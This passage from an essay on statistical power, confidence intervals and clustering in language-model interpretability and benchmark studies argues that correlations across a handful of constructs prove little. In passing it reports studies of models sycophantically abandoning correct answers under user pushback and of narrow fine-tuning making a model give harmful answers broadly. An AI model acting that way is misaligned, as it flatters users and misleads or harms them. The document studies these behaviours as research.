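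Even a perfect relationship can't be expected to produce an observed correlation above the square root of the criterion's reliability. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 language models a questionnaire about their own behaviour and compared their answers with human ratings of the models' writing on five traits, including verbosity and guardedness (a tendency to be cautious and refuse ambiguous requests). The ratings were the criterion, and their reliability ranged from 0.31 to 0.62, so the highest correlations to be expected were between 0.55 and 0.78.

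The average correlation was only 0.09, well below any of these ceilings. For guardedness, which had the most reliable ratings, it was −0.14 before correction for noise and −0.18 after, so unreliable ratings don't explain the lack of a positive relationship. For verbosity, the correction raised the correlation from 0.40 to 0.71, but it also increased the uncertainty, because it multiplies both ends of the interval by the same factor. The interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70 before correction and from −0.32 to 1.24 after, which exceeds the maximum possible correlation of 1.

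Reliability also depends on how much the constructs differ. In the invented data, the standard error of a probe accuracy of 0.76 measured on 500 items is about 0.019. The first five probe accuracies have a standard deviation of only 0.035, so noise accounts for about 30 per cent of their variance. Even if the team measured steering perfectly, a true correlation of 1 across those five constructs would appear as about 0.84. Including sentiment widens the spread enough to raise the reliability of probe accuracy to about 0.96.

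More items help with this problem. With 5,000 items per construct, probe accuracy would be about 96 per cent reliable across the first five constructs as well, but the Fisher interval for the class would still be very wide.

The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated, which may not be true here because the team evaluates the probe and the steering on the same 500 items. If a batch of oddly worded prompts makes both look worse for one construct, the shared error pushes the correlation up. Using half the items for the probe and the other half for steering would avoid this, but would make the measurements somewhat noisier.

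### A weak correlation across six models

A small sample also makes it hard to show that a relationship is absent or negligible. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) provides an example with six data points, each a model rather than a construct. Each model judged whether 200 hotel reviews were truthful or deceptive, and a simulated user then disagreed with its answer. Jittham recorded how often each model initially called a review truthful and how often it gave up a correct answer under pressure.

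GPT-4.1 called 92.5 per cent of the reviews truthful and gave up a correct answer in only 13 per cent of trials, the lowest rate of the six models. Jittham suspected a ceiling effect, since a model that already calls nearly every review truthful can't move much further in that direction. If this explanation held generally, models that began with more "truthful" answers should have given up correct answers less often. The correlation between the two was −0.16 (p = 0.77).

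An appendix calls this result inconclusive and says that it is not evidence against the ceiling effect. The appendix gives an approximate interval of −0.85 to 0.70, and recalculating from the published values with the Fisher formula gives −0.86 to 0.75. Both intervals are consistent with a strong ceiling effect, no relationship, or a strong relationship in the opposite direction.

Jittham also notes that the negative correlation comes mainly from GPT-4.1. Without that model, the correlation is about 0.54, with an interval from −0.65 to 0.96. Although the study included 4,800 judgements, the sign of the correlation depends on whether one of its six models is included. Jittham recommends using at least 15 to 20 models, but by the calculation in the same appendix, even a correlation of 0.50 would need about 29.

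A weak correlation starts to be informative with a few dozen points. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, compared automatic quality scores with people's ratings of counterfactual explanations, which show what change to an input would change a model's prediction. They used 25 or 30 explanations from each of three datasets, which they calculated would give 80 per cent power to detect correlations of 0.50 or more. They argued that a score can stand in for human judgement only if the two are strongly correlated, and that a correlation below 0.30 would have little practical use.

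With 30 explanations, an observed correlation of 0.10 has a Fisher interval from −0.27 to 0.44, so it is evidence against a true correlation of 0.50. With six constructs, the interval runs from −0.77 to 0.84, so the six-construct team could not dismiss probe accuracy as a guide to steering. Liedeker and colleagues also found that the correlations depended heavily on the dataset, so even the results from their larger samples apply only to the kind of data they came from.

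### The case against population-level claims

These calculations support a general argument against using a very small construct set to make a population-level claim, meaning a claim about constructs in general or about a stated class of them:

1. To support a population-level claim that two measurements are related, a result has to be unlikely if the correlation across the population is zero or too small to matter.
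2. When the result is a correlation across constructs, its precision depends mainly on the number of constructs, and extra items can't make up for a small number.
3. With about six constructs, most observed correlations are compatible with no relationship and with a very strong one. Those that reach significance greatly exaggerate a modest true correlation.
4. A single unusual construct can produce a significant correlation that the other constructs do not share.
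5. A correlation across about six constructs is therefore usually too weak, on its own, to support a population-level claim.

The argument assumes, in the team's favor, that it sampled its constructs at random. If it picked familiar ones without a sampling frame, the intervals also leave out the error from that choice. But the conclusion is qualified by "usually" and "on its own". A critic could reply that some correlations are too large to dismiss, better statistical methods can get more out of six points, or the team has other evidence to add.

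### Very large correlations

The reply about very large correlations is partly right. If all six constructs fell in the same order on both measurements, the exact p-value would be 2/720, or 0.003. Given random sampling and an analysis chosen in advance, that would be good evidence of a positive relationship in the class. We would learn much less from it about the strength of the relationship. Even a Pearson correlation of 0.93 has a Fisher interval that starts at 0.47, and the invented data show that one construct can produce a correlation of that size.

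In a well-known brain-imaging study, thirteen people played a virtual ball game in a scanner while the other players, actually a computer program, left them out. Their reported distress correlated at 0.88 with activity in one brain region. Bertoldo, Zandonella Callegher and Altoè (2022), in *Designing Studies and Evaluating Research Results*, examined what such a design could show if the true correlation were 0.25, a value they took from earlier critics of this kind of research. The study would have had 13 per cent power, and only correlations beyond 0.55 would have been significant. On average, significant correlations would have been 2.6 times the size of the true correlation, and 3 per cent of them would have had the wrong sign.

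However, low power can't fully explain a correlation of 0.88. Its Fisher interval runs from 0.64 to 0.96, far above 0.25. If the true correlation were 0.25, a sample of 13 would reach 0.88 only about once in 2,200 attempts. Either the true correlation was higher than the critics thought, or something besides ordinary sampling error raised the estimate. Reporting the highest of many correlations would raise it, and brain scans let researchers test correlations at a great many locations.

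A steering benchmark also offers many places to look for a correlation. Suppose a team tries 20 combinations of layer and steering strength, and probe accuracy and steering effect are unrelated in all of them. If the 20 results were independent, the chance that at least one correlation reached 0.93 in either direction would be about 14 per cent. Results from neighbouring layers are not independent, so the actual chance would be lower, but still well above the 0.8 per cent for a single planned test.

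### Resampling six points

The bootstrap is a popular way to get an interval without assuming a bell curve. The team would draw six constructs from its six with replacement, so that some could appear more than once and others not at all, and calculate the correlation. It would repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95 per cent of the results as the percentile interval.

In the invented data, the bootstrap does show that the correlation depends on sentiment. A resample leaves sentiment out with probability (5/6)⁶, or about 33 per cent. The correlations from those resamples scatter widely around zero, while nearly all the others are close to 1, so the interval runs from well below zero to almost 1. The leave-one-out check shows the same dependence with six calculations.

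In other cases the bootstrap interval is much too narrow. If the six constructs fall in exactly the same order on both measurements, they do so in every resample, so every resampled Spearman correlation is 1 and the interval runs from 1 to 1. But six constructs can easily line up by chance when the correlation across the whole class is well below 1. The interval doesn't reflect this because the bootstrap resamples only the constructs that were tested, and an untested one might be readable but hard to steer.

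Bootstrap percentile intervals are too narrow when the sample is small. For this reason, *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) calls the common habit of using the bootstrap for small samples and classical formulas for large ones backward. For the average of six values, the paper's approximation implies a percentile interval about 30 per cent narrower than the standard t interval.

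*The Assessment of Performance of Correlation Estimates in Discrete Bivariate Distributions* (2015) simulated samples of ten pairs of discrete values with a true correlation of 0.25. The 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value 78 per cent of the time with the basic bootstrap, 92 per cent with the percentile bootstrap and 94.6 per cent with the Fisher formula. Some refined bootstraps came close to the Fisher formula, but the estimates were still imprecise. The Fisher intervals were about 1.2 wide on average, more than half the possible range from −1 to 1.

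### Adding prior evidence

A prior can help because it adds information that the six constructs do not contain. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a distribution describing what the team considers plausible before seeing the data. The team then combines the prior with the data, weighting each by its precision. For a correlation, the team can do this approximately on the Fisher scale.

Suppose a sceptical team centres its prior on a correlation of zero, while another team centres its prior on 0.60. Both priors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the Fisher scale, and each team combines its prior with the same observed correlation of 0.80. These figures are illustrative.

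| Data | Sceptical team's estimate | Hopeful team's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 constructs | 0.44 (−0.26 to 0.84) | 0.70 (0.13 to 0.92) |
| 24 constructs | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The two teams still disagree about whether zero is plausible after six constructs, but they nearly agree after 24. Each team's prior has a standard deviation of 0.5, which equals the standard error from a study of seven constructs, since 1/√(7 − 3) = 0.5. Each prior therefore outweighs the team's six-construct study.

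Priors are still useful. The sceptical prior reduces the estimate from 0.80 to 0.44, which counteracts the exaggeration that Gelman and Carlin describe, and a prior based on good earlier studies adds evidence. For readability and steering, though, a team could defend either a weak or a strong expectation, because Billa found a correlation of 0.18 across varied constructs and at least 0.86 across closely matched ones. The team would have to justify its choice before seeing its results and report how the estimate changes under the alternative. If the claim holds only under the hopeful prior, most of the support comes from the earlier studies, and readers need to check which constructs those studies covered.

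## Counting independent observations

The intervals and thresholds in the previous section all depend on the number of constructs. Many studies report a much larger number because they measure each construct several times and count every measurement. Suppose the six-construct team repeats its benchmark at 26 layers and plots all 156 pairs of readings. If the correlation is 0.50, the same formula gives a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ when the team enters 156 independent points and 0.31 when it enters six.

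The number of independent observations depends on the unit of inference. For a claim about constructs in general, all the measurements on one construct count as one observation. The team can check its result by reducing the data to one number per construct and rerunning the test. If the p-value rises by several orders of magnitude, the original was small mostly because the test treated repeated measurements of the same construct as independent.

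### Layers of one model

Billa pooled the readings from five broad construct families at the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, which gave 130 points with a Spearman correlation of 0.78. Both quantities rise towards the end of the network, so Billa also controlled for depth by removing their linear trends with layer number and correlating what remained. This partial correlation was 0.51, with a p-value below 10⁻⁹. The standard formula gives that p-value when the 130 points are treated as independent.

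Neighbouring layers are not independent, because each layer adds its output to the activations from the previous layer. For arithmetic, readability in the last five layers was 0.26, 0.55, 0.69, 0.64 and 0.57, so the value at one layer roughly predicts the next. In all five families, readability was zero throughout the first 16 layers, which account for 80 of the 130 points.

Those zeros could produce a strong correlation even if the nonzero values are unrelated. Suppose two measurements are both zero at the first 16 layers and positive at the last ten, with unrelated sizes within those ten. Their expected Spearman correlation is 0.93. Controlling for depth removes only part of this, because a straight line is a poor fit for a curve that stays flat and then jumps. If the late values are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, a partial correlation of about 0.35 remains, and the standard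 formula for 130 points gives it a p-value of about 0.00005.

Billa also ran a permutation test, shuffling the steering effects among the layers of each family. None of 10,000 shuffles produced a correlation as high as 0.78, so the p-value was below 0.0001. But shuffling turns smooth curves into jagged ones, and two jagged curves rarely match by chance. Billa acknowledges that the test does not preserve the resemblance between neighbouring layers and relies on the control for depth to correct for this. That control removes a trend, but its p-value is still calculated as if the residuals at neighbouring layers were independent.

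Treating each family as one observation gives a more believable p-value. The five partial correlations range from 0.37 for geography to 0.87 for sequences. Averaging them on the Fisher scale gives 0.71, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.42 to 0.87 and a p-value of about 0.005. The relationship still holds, although the p-value is at least five million times larger. It may partly reflect the jump in late layers, and all five families come from one model.

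So n = 130 is the number of places where Billa looked, and a claim about constructs in general has an n of five. The n of five also applies to Billa's practical advice to steer at the most readable layer. In four families, steering there gave at least 99.7 per cent of the largest effect available at any layer. For geography, the most readable layer was the last one, where steering did almost nothing, though excluding that layer solved the problem.

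### Seeds, paraphrases and repeated answers

A new random seed can count as an independent observation if the claim is about a random procedure, such as whether fine-tuning a certain model on certain data usually makes it misbehave, because someone repeating that study would keep the model and data and draw new seeds. For a claim about constructs or models, extra seeds only show how stable each measurement is.

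Paraphrases are also repeats. Most of Billa's narrow construct families contain 176 prompts, made by putting about 44 items into each of four templates. The sample size is about 44 for testing whether a result holds for new items, and four for testing whether it holds for new wordings.

A language model can also answer one prompt many times. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studied why a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad advice starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. After fine-tuning, 27.7 per cent of 2,100 answers were misaligned. The answers came from 83 prompts and three seeds. For each seed, there were 50 answers to each of eight prompts and four to each of the other 75.

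Nadaf uses the prompt as the unit of inference because answers to the same prompt resemble each other. When a finer unit would change a result, Nadaf reports both versions. The published interval runs from 21.3 to 34.6 per cent. Treating the 2,100 answers as independent would give an interval of 25.8 to 29.6 per cent, less than a third as wide. Judging by the widths of the two intervals, the 2,100 answers carry about as much information as 170 independent ones.

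The choice of unit also affects how to read a rate of zero. When Nadaf removed a small set of directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, none of the 83 prompts produced a misaligned answer. If those prompts were a random sample, up to about 3.5 per cent of similar prompts could still produce one. Nadaf also notes that all the measurements come from one model, a limitation that adding prompts would not remove.

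In a randomized experiment, the unit is easier to find because it is whatever the researcher randomized. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (Panossian, 2026) tested whether two language models build more similar programs from a theory written as explicit instructions than from one written as connected prose. The experiment consisted of 320 calls to the models, in 16 blocks of 20. For each block, one random bit decided which half of the calls received the instructions and which half received the prose.

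Panossian therefore counts 16 independently randomized units and treats the calls within them as repeated measurements. The significance test enumerates all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible assignments of the random bits. Shuffling the 320 calls separately would have included assignments that the design could not produce. The study did not support its main hypothesis, and one of its two hypothesis stages had no p-value below 0.059. A benchmark team has no random bits to count, so it has to work out the independent unit from its claim.

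### Circuits from resampled prompts

Repeated measurements can still show how noisy one observation is. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard measured how much a circuit depends on the prompts used to find it. They used three language tasks and three models, GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. For each combination of task and model, they resampled the original prompts with replacement 100 times and ran the whole circuit-finding procedure on each sample.

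They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections found in both circuits divided by the number found in either. Under resampling, the index averaged 0.56, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72 per cent of their connections. It was 0.79 when they generated new prompts and 0.80 when they paraphrased the old ones. Since resampling is meant to imitate drawing new data, the 0.56 figure may overstate how much a circuit would change in a real replication.

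Méloux and colleagues trace part of the instability to the prompts. In GPT-2 Small, they could calculate each connection's effect exactly, and it typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. With a common fast approximation, the variation was larger than the average. Analysis choices added to the instability. On one task in a Llama model, changing how the procedure combined scores and replaced activations produced a circuit with an overlap of only 0.09 with the reference circuit.

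As a tentative rule, they suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap across at least 100 resamples exceeds 0.8. A team that follows this rule gets at least 100 circuits for each task and model. Because those circuits all come from one set of prompts, they count as a single observation with an error bar when the claim is about circuits in general.

### Models from the same family

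Models from one developer often share their architecture and training data and differ mainly in size. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) studied 21 models in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*. Five came from each of four families (BLOOM, OPT, XGLM and Qwen3), and the other was SmolLM3.

The study compared four measures of how similarly a model represents different languages. One, average neuron correlation, measures how consistently each neuron responds to a sentence and its translation. Another, local overlap, measures how often the nearest neighbours of a token's activations come from other languages. The researchers fine-tuned each model on English data, tested it in other languages on five tasks, and checked whether either of these two measures predicted average accuracy.

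| Measure | Correlation across 21 models | p, shuffling all models | p, shuffling within families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average neuron correlation | 0.84 | 0.0001 | 0.405 |
| Local overlap | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.014 |

Both tests shuffle the accuracies among the models and count how often the correlation is at least as high as the observed one. One test shuffles across all 21 models, which removes the differences between families. Those differences alone could produce a strong correlation, because OPT, which was trained almost entirely on English, scores low on everything, while Qwen3 scores high. The other test shuffles only within families, which preserves those differences, so it shows whether the order of the models within each family adds to the correlation.

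For neuron correlation, the p-value rose from 0.0001 to 0.405, and Holmström and colleagues conclude that its association with accuracy comes from differences between model families. They say the effective sample size for comparing families is closer to five than to 21. By the Fisher formula, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.84 is 0.64 to 0.93 with 21 independent models and −0.16 to 0.99 with five.

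The within-family result for neuron correlation is less clearly negative than its p-value of 0.405 suggests. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.90 in BLOOM, 1.00 in OPT and 0.70 in Qwen3, but −0.70 in XGLM. The test used the correlation across all 21 models, which depends partly on how far apart the members of each family are in the overall ranking. A test using the plain average of the four family correlations would give a one-sided p-value of about 0.03 for neuron correlation and 0.002 for local overlap. This calculation was done after the results were known, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test, but it shows that the choice of statistic matters when each family has only five members.

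Local overlap looks better on both tests, though model size may explain part of this. In most families, larger models share more across languages and do better on the tasks. Holmström and colleagues controlled for size across all the models and for family in the permutation test, but report these as separate checks. Even a clear result within these families would not show that the relationship holds in a new one.

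### Pairs that share a model

Comparing models in pairs makes the count grow even faster. Twenty models form 380 ordered pairs, but a replication would sample models, and each new model adds a whole set of pairs.

Sadeghi and Becker found that steering transferred less well than probing in 11 of 12 comparisons, which came from testing two constructs on each of the six ordered pairs of three models. Twelve fair coin flips would give at least 11 heads only 0.3 per cent of the time, but these comparisons are not independent, because each model belongs to four of the six pairs. Each transferred direction is also scored as a fraction of what the receiving model's own direction achieves. If that baseline is underestimated by chance, the transferred direction looks better than it should in both pairs with that receiver. Sadeghi and Becker call the result a consistent tendency, which is a fair description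 of evidence from three models.

When a study relates two properties of pairs, such as how similar two models are internally and how similarly they behave, pairs that share a model aren't independent. A Mantel test can account for this by shuffling the model labels and moving each model's pairs with it. With three models there are only six arrangements, so the p-value can't fall below 1/6.

### Constructs with different names

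A team that counts each construct once can still count too many if some of its constructs largely measure the same thing. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, which they grouped under 11 concepts such as reasoning, knowledge and refusal. They dropped eight benchmarks that failed quality checks. If reasoning and knowledge are distinct, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. Except for summarization, the capability concepts often failed this test.

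Results on individual questions were similar. Desai and colleagues predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either one ability score for a pair of benchmarks or a separate score for each. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, separate scores improved the predictions by only 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. The reasoning and knowledge benchmarks were therefore no easier to tell apart than the two reasoning benchmarks.

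Using separate scores for refusal and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) gave the largest gain, 0.062. But models that scored well on one tended to score badly on the other, and this kind of single ability score cannot represent opposites. Two negatively correlated constructs are no more independent than two with an equally strong positive correlation.

A shared scoring method can also make constructs overlap. Desai and colleagues used a Mantel test on a subset of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks to study why two benchmarks rank models similarly. Sharing a score format, such as multiple choice or grading by another language model, predicted similarity about twice as strongly as sharing a concept. If the six-construct team used one language model to grade sycophancy, refusal and toxicity, and a word count to score formality, the first three constructs could have similar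 scores because they shared a grader.

These correlations are across models, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability, which may raise scores on many benchmarks at once. A steering study compares constructs inside one model, so it also needs to measure how they are related there, for example by the angles between probe directions. Nadaf made a similar measurement for the contrast between a reckless and a careful speaker in four unrelated domains, including code and sports. The sets of directions for different domains overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random ones. A study that counted recklessness in each domain as a separate construct would therefore have far fewer than four independent observations.

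### The design effect

Survey statisticians use the design effect to calculate how much information clustering removes. Suppose K constructs fall into clusters of g similar ones. Their intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the share of the variance between constructs that comes from differences between clusters. For an average, the constructs are worth

K / [1 + (g − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 24 constructs in six clusters of four and ρ = 0.5, the denominator is 2.5, so the constructs are worth 9.6. Adding more constructs to the same six clusters helps little. Forty in each would give 240 constructs worth 11.7 independent ones, and the limit is 6/0.5 = 12.

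A correlation loses less. Two similar constructs distort it only if they resemble each other on both measurements, so the formula uses the product of the two intraclass correlations:

K / [1 + (g − 1)ρₓρᵧ]

This version of the formula holds when the two measurements are unrelated, as a significance test assumes under its null hypothesis. If ρ is 0.5 for both probe accuracy and steering effect, the denominator is 1.75 and the 24 constructs count as about 14 independent observations.

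| ρ for both measurements (illustrative) | 24 constructs are worth, for an average | For a correlation | Smallest significant correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 24 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 13.7 | 20.2 | 0.44 |
| 0.50 | 9.6 | 13.7 | 0.54 |
| 0.75 | 7.4 | 8.9 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 0.81 |

At ρ = 0.5, a team that ignored the clusters would keep using 0.40 as its significance threshold and would find a significant correlation between unrelated measurements about 15 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent. With the clusters taken into account, an observed correlation of 0.80 would have an interval from about 0.46 to 0.94, compared with 0.59 to 0.91 for 24 independent constructs.

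The team will rarely know ρ. Billa's narrow families suggest that it isn't always close to zero. Eight of them contrast everyday physical properties, such as hot and cold or loud and quiet. All eight had a readability of 0.11 or less in Gemma-2-2B, while other families reached 0.50. Treating these eight as a group only after seeing their values exaggerates the difference, so the team should group its constructs before measuring them. It can then simulate the study with several values of ρ.

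### Many models and few constructs

A team that tests six constructs on 50 models gets 300 points, but averaging each construct over the models leaves only six. The team also cannot learn by adding models what an untested construct would do.

In Billa's data, readability in Gemma-2-2B predicted the steering effect in Qwen2.5-7B (correlation 0.85) and Llama-3.1-8B (0.88) almost as well as readability in those models themselves did. Because one model's results can repeat another's this closely, the 116 points from all five models provide little more evidence for a claim about constructs than the 24 from one model.

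Testing more models supports claims about models. Across five sizes of Pythia, Billa's correlation rose from 0.42 in the smallest to 0.86 in the largest, a difference that testing one model could not have revealed. If six constructs ranked in the same order in 50 models from many families, a company planning to monitor those six in its next model would have good reason to expect the same order. A claim about both constructs and models requires sampling both and treating both as random in the analysis. When constructs keep a similar order across models, most of the budget should go to new constructs.

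## Simulating power and precision before collecting data

Once a team knows what its claim covers and how many independent observations it will have, it can work out, before running any prompts, how often the study would succeed. Formulas are enough for simple designs, but in the six-construct benchmark the measurements are noisy, some constructs may resemble each other, and the team may add more models. For a design like this, the team can simulate many datasets with a known correlation, analyse each one exactly as it plans to analyse the real data, and count how often the analysis finds the correlation.

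Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, proposed simulation as a general method for estimating power in natural language processing research. Their algorithm needs a way to generate data with an assumed effect, a statistical test, a sample size and a significance threshold. It generates thousands of datasets, tests each one, and reports the share of results that are significant and in the same direction as the assumed effect.

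Card and colleagues found that researchers in natural language processing often compare models on test sets that are too small. One standard test, which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases, has 1,725 items. They estimated that a new model would have to beat the best existing one by 1.62 percentage points for the comparison to have 80 per cent power. Papers that claimed a record on this test had improved on their baselines by an average of 0.63 points.

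### The procedure

Most of Card and colleagues' examples compare two systems on a set of items. The same algorithm works for a correlation across constructs if the simulation also generates the constructs.

1. Choose ρ, the smallest true correlation that would matter.
2. Draw K pairs of true values, one pair per construct, with correlation ρ. If some constructs are similar, build each value partly from a pair that the whole cluster shares.
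3. Turn the true values into measurements by adding item noise, which shrinks with the square root of m. If there are several models, also add a separate deviation for each construct in each model, then average over the models.
4. Run the whole planned analysis, including any rule for dropping constructs or choosing the operating point.
5. Repeat this several thousand times and record the power, the width of the interval, the sign errors and the exaggeration.
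6. Repeat everything for other values of K, m and ρ, including a ρ of zero.

For one model, with every draw taken from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the core of the program is short:

```
choose rho, K, m and c (the share of variance due to clusters)
repeat 10,000 times:
    for each cluster:   draw (a, b) with correlation rho
    for each construct: draw (u, v) with correlation rho
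        x = sqrt(c)*a + sqrt(1-c)*u + probe noise/sqrt(m)
        y = sqrt(c)*b + sqrt(1-c)*v + steering noise/sqrt(m)
    run the planned analysis on the K pairs (x, y)
    save the estimate, p-value and interval

power        = share of runs significant with the sign of rho
sign errors  = share of significant runs with the opposite sign
exaggeration = mean |estimate| in significant runs / |rho|
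precision    = median width of the interval
```

The hardest value to choose is ρ, because few people know what a correlation of 0.50 means in practice. It may help to imagine a team using probe accuracy to guess which of two constructs is easier to steer. If the values follow a bivariate normal distribution, the guess is right with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 60 per cent for a correlation of 0.30, 67 per cent for 0.50 and 75 per cent for 0.70. A team that would change its practice only if the guess were right at least two times in three should set ρ at 0.50.

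An estimated power of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points with 10,000 repetitions and about 2.5 points with 1,000. For comparing rough designs, 1,000 repetitions are enough.

The run with ρ set to zero checks the analysis for false positives. A test at the 5 per cent level should be significant in no more than about 5 per cent of these datasets. If the rate is higher, the test might be ignoring clusters, or the plan might let the team search for a good operating point. With 20 independent tries, at least one would be significant in 64 per cent of studies with no true effect. A rate below 5 per cent is not necessarily a fault. For example, the highest rate the exact Spearman test can have across six constructs without exceeding 5 per cent is 3.3 per cent.

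Running the exact planned test also reveals designs that cannot work. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026) examines whether language models work out variable names from decompiled code or supply them from memory. Decompiled code is source code reconstructed from a finished program, without the original variable names. Asjad's registered plan compared normal and scrambled versions of five functions and required a p-value below 0.05 from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Because this test uses only the signs and ranks of the differences, the lowest p-value it can give with five pairs is 2/2⁵, or 0.0625. A simulation would therefore have shown zero power for every effect size. Asjad reported this as a defect in the preregistration and extended the study to more functions.

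### Power with 6 to 48 constructs

For a first look, the team can use the Fisher transformation instead of a simulation. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and artanh is the Fisher transformation, then for a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level

power ≈ Φ(artanh(ρ) × √(K − 3) − 1.96)

The formula leaves out significant results in the wrong direction, which are rare except when power is very low, but the table includes them. All the table's entries are Fisher approximations for the running example, not simulation results, and they assume that the constructs are independent and the measurements have no noise.

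| Constructs | Power if ρ = 0.30 | Power if ρ = 0.50 | Power if ρ = 0.70 | Smallest ρ with 80% power | 95% interval around an observed 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8% | 16% | 32% | 0.92 | −0.52 to 0.93 |
| 12 | 15% | 38% | 74% | 0.73 | −0.10 to 0.83 |
| 24 | 29% | 71% | 98% | 0.55 | 0.12 to 0.75 |
| 48 | 55% | 96% | over 99% | 0.39 | 0.25 to 0.69 |

With six constructs, the team would miss a true correlation of 0.50 about five times in six. It would have a good chance of detecting a correlation only if probe accuracy predicted the steering effect almost perfectly. For 80 per cent power, the team would need about 85 constructs if the true correlation is 0.30, 29 if it is 0.50 and 14 if it is 0.70.

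The approximation is slightly off when K is very small. For six constructs and a true correlation of 0.30, it gives a power of 8 per cent instead of 9. That difference hardly matters here, but the formula also leaves out clusters, dropped constructs and analysis choices, any of which can matter a great deal. The simulation should replace the table before the team commits its budget.

### How many items each construct needs

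Item noise weakens the expected correlation, so it raises the number of constructs the team needs. If probe accuracy and steering effect both have a reliability of 0.80, a true correlation of 0.50 appears as 0.40 on average, and the team needs 47 constructs instead of 29 to reach 80 per cent power.

The number of items determines the reliability. For both measurements, the next table uses the illustrative standard deviations from earlier, 0.20 between constructs and 0.50 between items. Every row has about 80 per cent power for a true correlation of 0.50, again by the Fisher approximation.

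| Items per construct | Reliability of each measurement | Constructs needed | Items in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 81 | 810 |
| 25 | 0.80 | 47 | 1,175 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 33 | 3,300 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 30 | 15,000 |

Going from 100 items per construct to 500 reduces the number of constructs needed by only three and adds almost 12,000 items. Spreading the planned 3,000 items across 30 constructs instead of six would raise the power from about 16 per cent to about 76 per cent. The team can enter what each construct and each item costs into the simulation and search for the cheapest combination that reaches its target.

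*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) provides tools for choosing the number of questions in an evaluation. It treats the questions as a random sample from an unseen population. The variance of a model's average score over n questions is then (V_q + V_a)/n, where V_q comes from differences in difficulty between questions and V_a from randomness in the model's answers. Asking each question R times divides V_a by R. In one of the paper's examples, answers are right or wrong and the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, which makes V_a twice V_q. Asking every question twice therefore reduces the total variance by a third, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds.

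Miller also applies this framework to planning. Suppose the team wants to detect an average difference of δ between two conditions tested on the same questions, such as a model with and without steering. Let V_q and V_a now describe the differences between the conditions. The standard calculation for 80 per cent power in a two-sided 5 per cent test gives

n = 7.85 × (V_q + V_a/R)/δ²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². With a total standard deviation of 0.50 between items, the team needs about 785 items to detect an average steering effect of 0.05 on sycophancy. Its planned 500 would detect an effect of about 0.063.

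The formula applies to a single construct. It has no term for differences between constructs, so the team cannot use it to decide how many constructs to include or to predict how precise a correlation across them will be. Miller recommends clustered standard errors when questions come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage. On one reading-comprehension test, these were about three times as large as ordinary standard errors. A team could treat constructs as clusters when it estimates the average steering effect, but six constructs are too few because the method relies on having many clusters.

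### The power ceiling

If the team enlarges a study by adding only items, power approaches a ceiling that is set by the number of constructs and can be below 100 per cent. Westfall, Kenny and Judd described this ceiling in 2014 for psychology experiments in which many participants respond to a few stimuli.

Suppose the team tests whether steering works better on six constructs about writing style than on six about factual content, and the true difference between the classes is 0.20, equal to the standard deviation between constructs. A t-test on the 12 construct averages has about 33 per cent power with 100 items per construct and about 35 per cent with unlimited items. Using 24 constructs per class would raise that maximum to about 92 per cent.

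The power table already shows the ceilings for a correlation, because it assumes measurements without noise. With six constructs and a true correlation of 0.50, a team cannot raise power much above 16 per cent, however many items it runs. Adding models does not remove the ceiling either, because it adds no constructs. If the team raises m or the number of models in a simulation while keeping K fixed, the power curve flattens, often well below 80 per cent.

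### Planning for precision

A study can have enough power and still give an imprecise estimate. With 29 constructs, the team has 80 per cent power to detect a true correlation of 0.50, but if it observes a correlation of 0.50, the confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.73. Readability could then be anything from a poor predictor of steerability to a very good one.

For an interval of about ±0.20 around an observed correlation of 0.50, the team needs about 57 constructs, which gives an interval from 0.28 to 0.67. For ±0.10, it needs about 219. To show that the correlation exceeds 0.30, not just zero, the whole interval must lie above 0.30. If the true correlation is 0.50, the team needs about 140 constructs for an 80 per cent chance of that result.

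Precision can also mean that the estimate would no longer change much if the team added constructs. Schönbrodt and Perugini studied this in 2013 by simulating samples that grew one observation at a time and recording when the correlation settled within a band around its true value. This matters to benchmark builders, who often publish a first version and add constructs later. With 24 constructs and a true correlation of 0.50, 95 per cent of first versions would yield a correlation between 0.12 and 0.75, so readers should expect a noticeably different value in the second version.

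Many teams will lack the resources to reach these numbers. The calculation is still useful, because a team that can manage only 12 constructs will know before it starts that it cannot estimate the correlation well, and can choose one of the narrower claims described earlier.

### Where the variances come from

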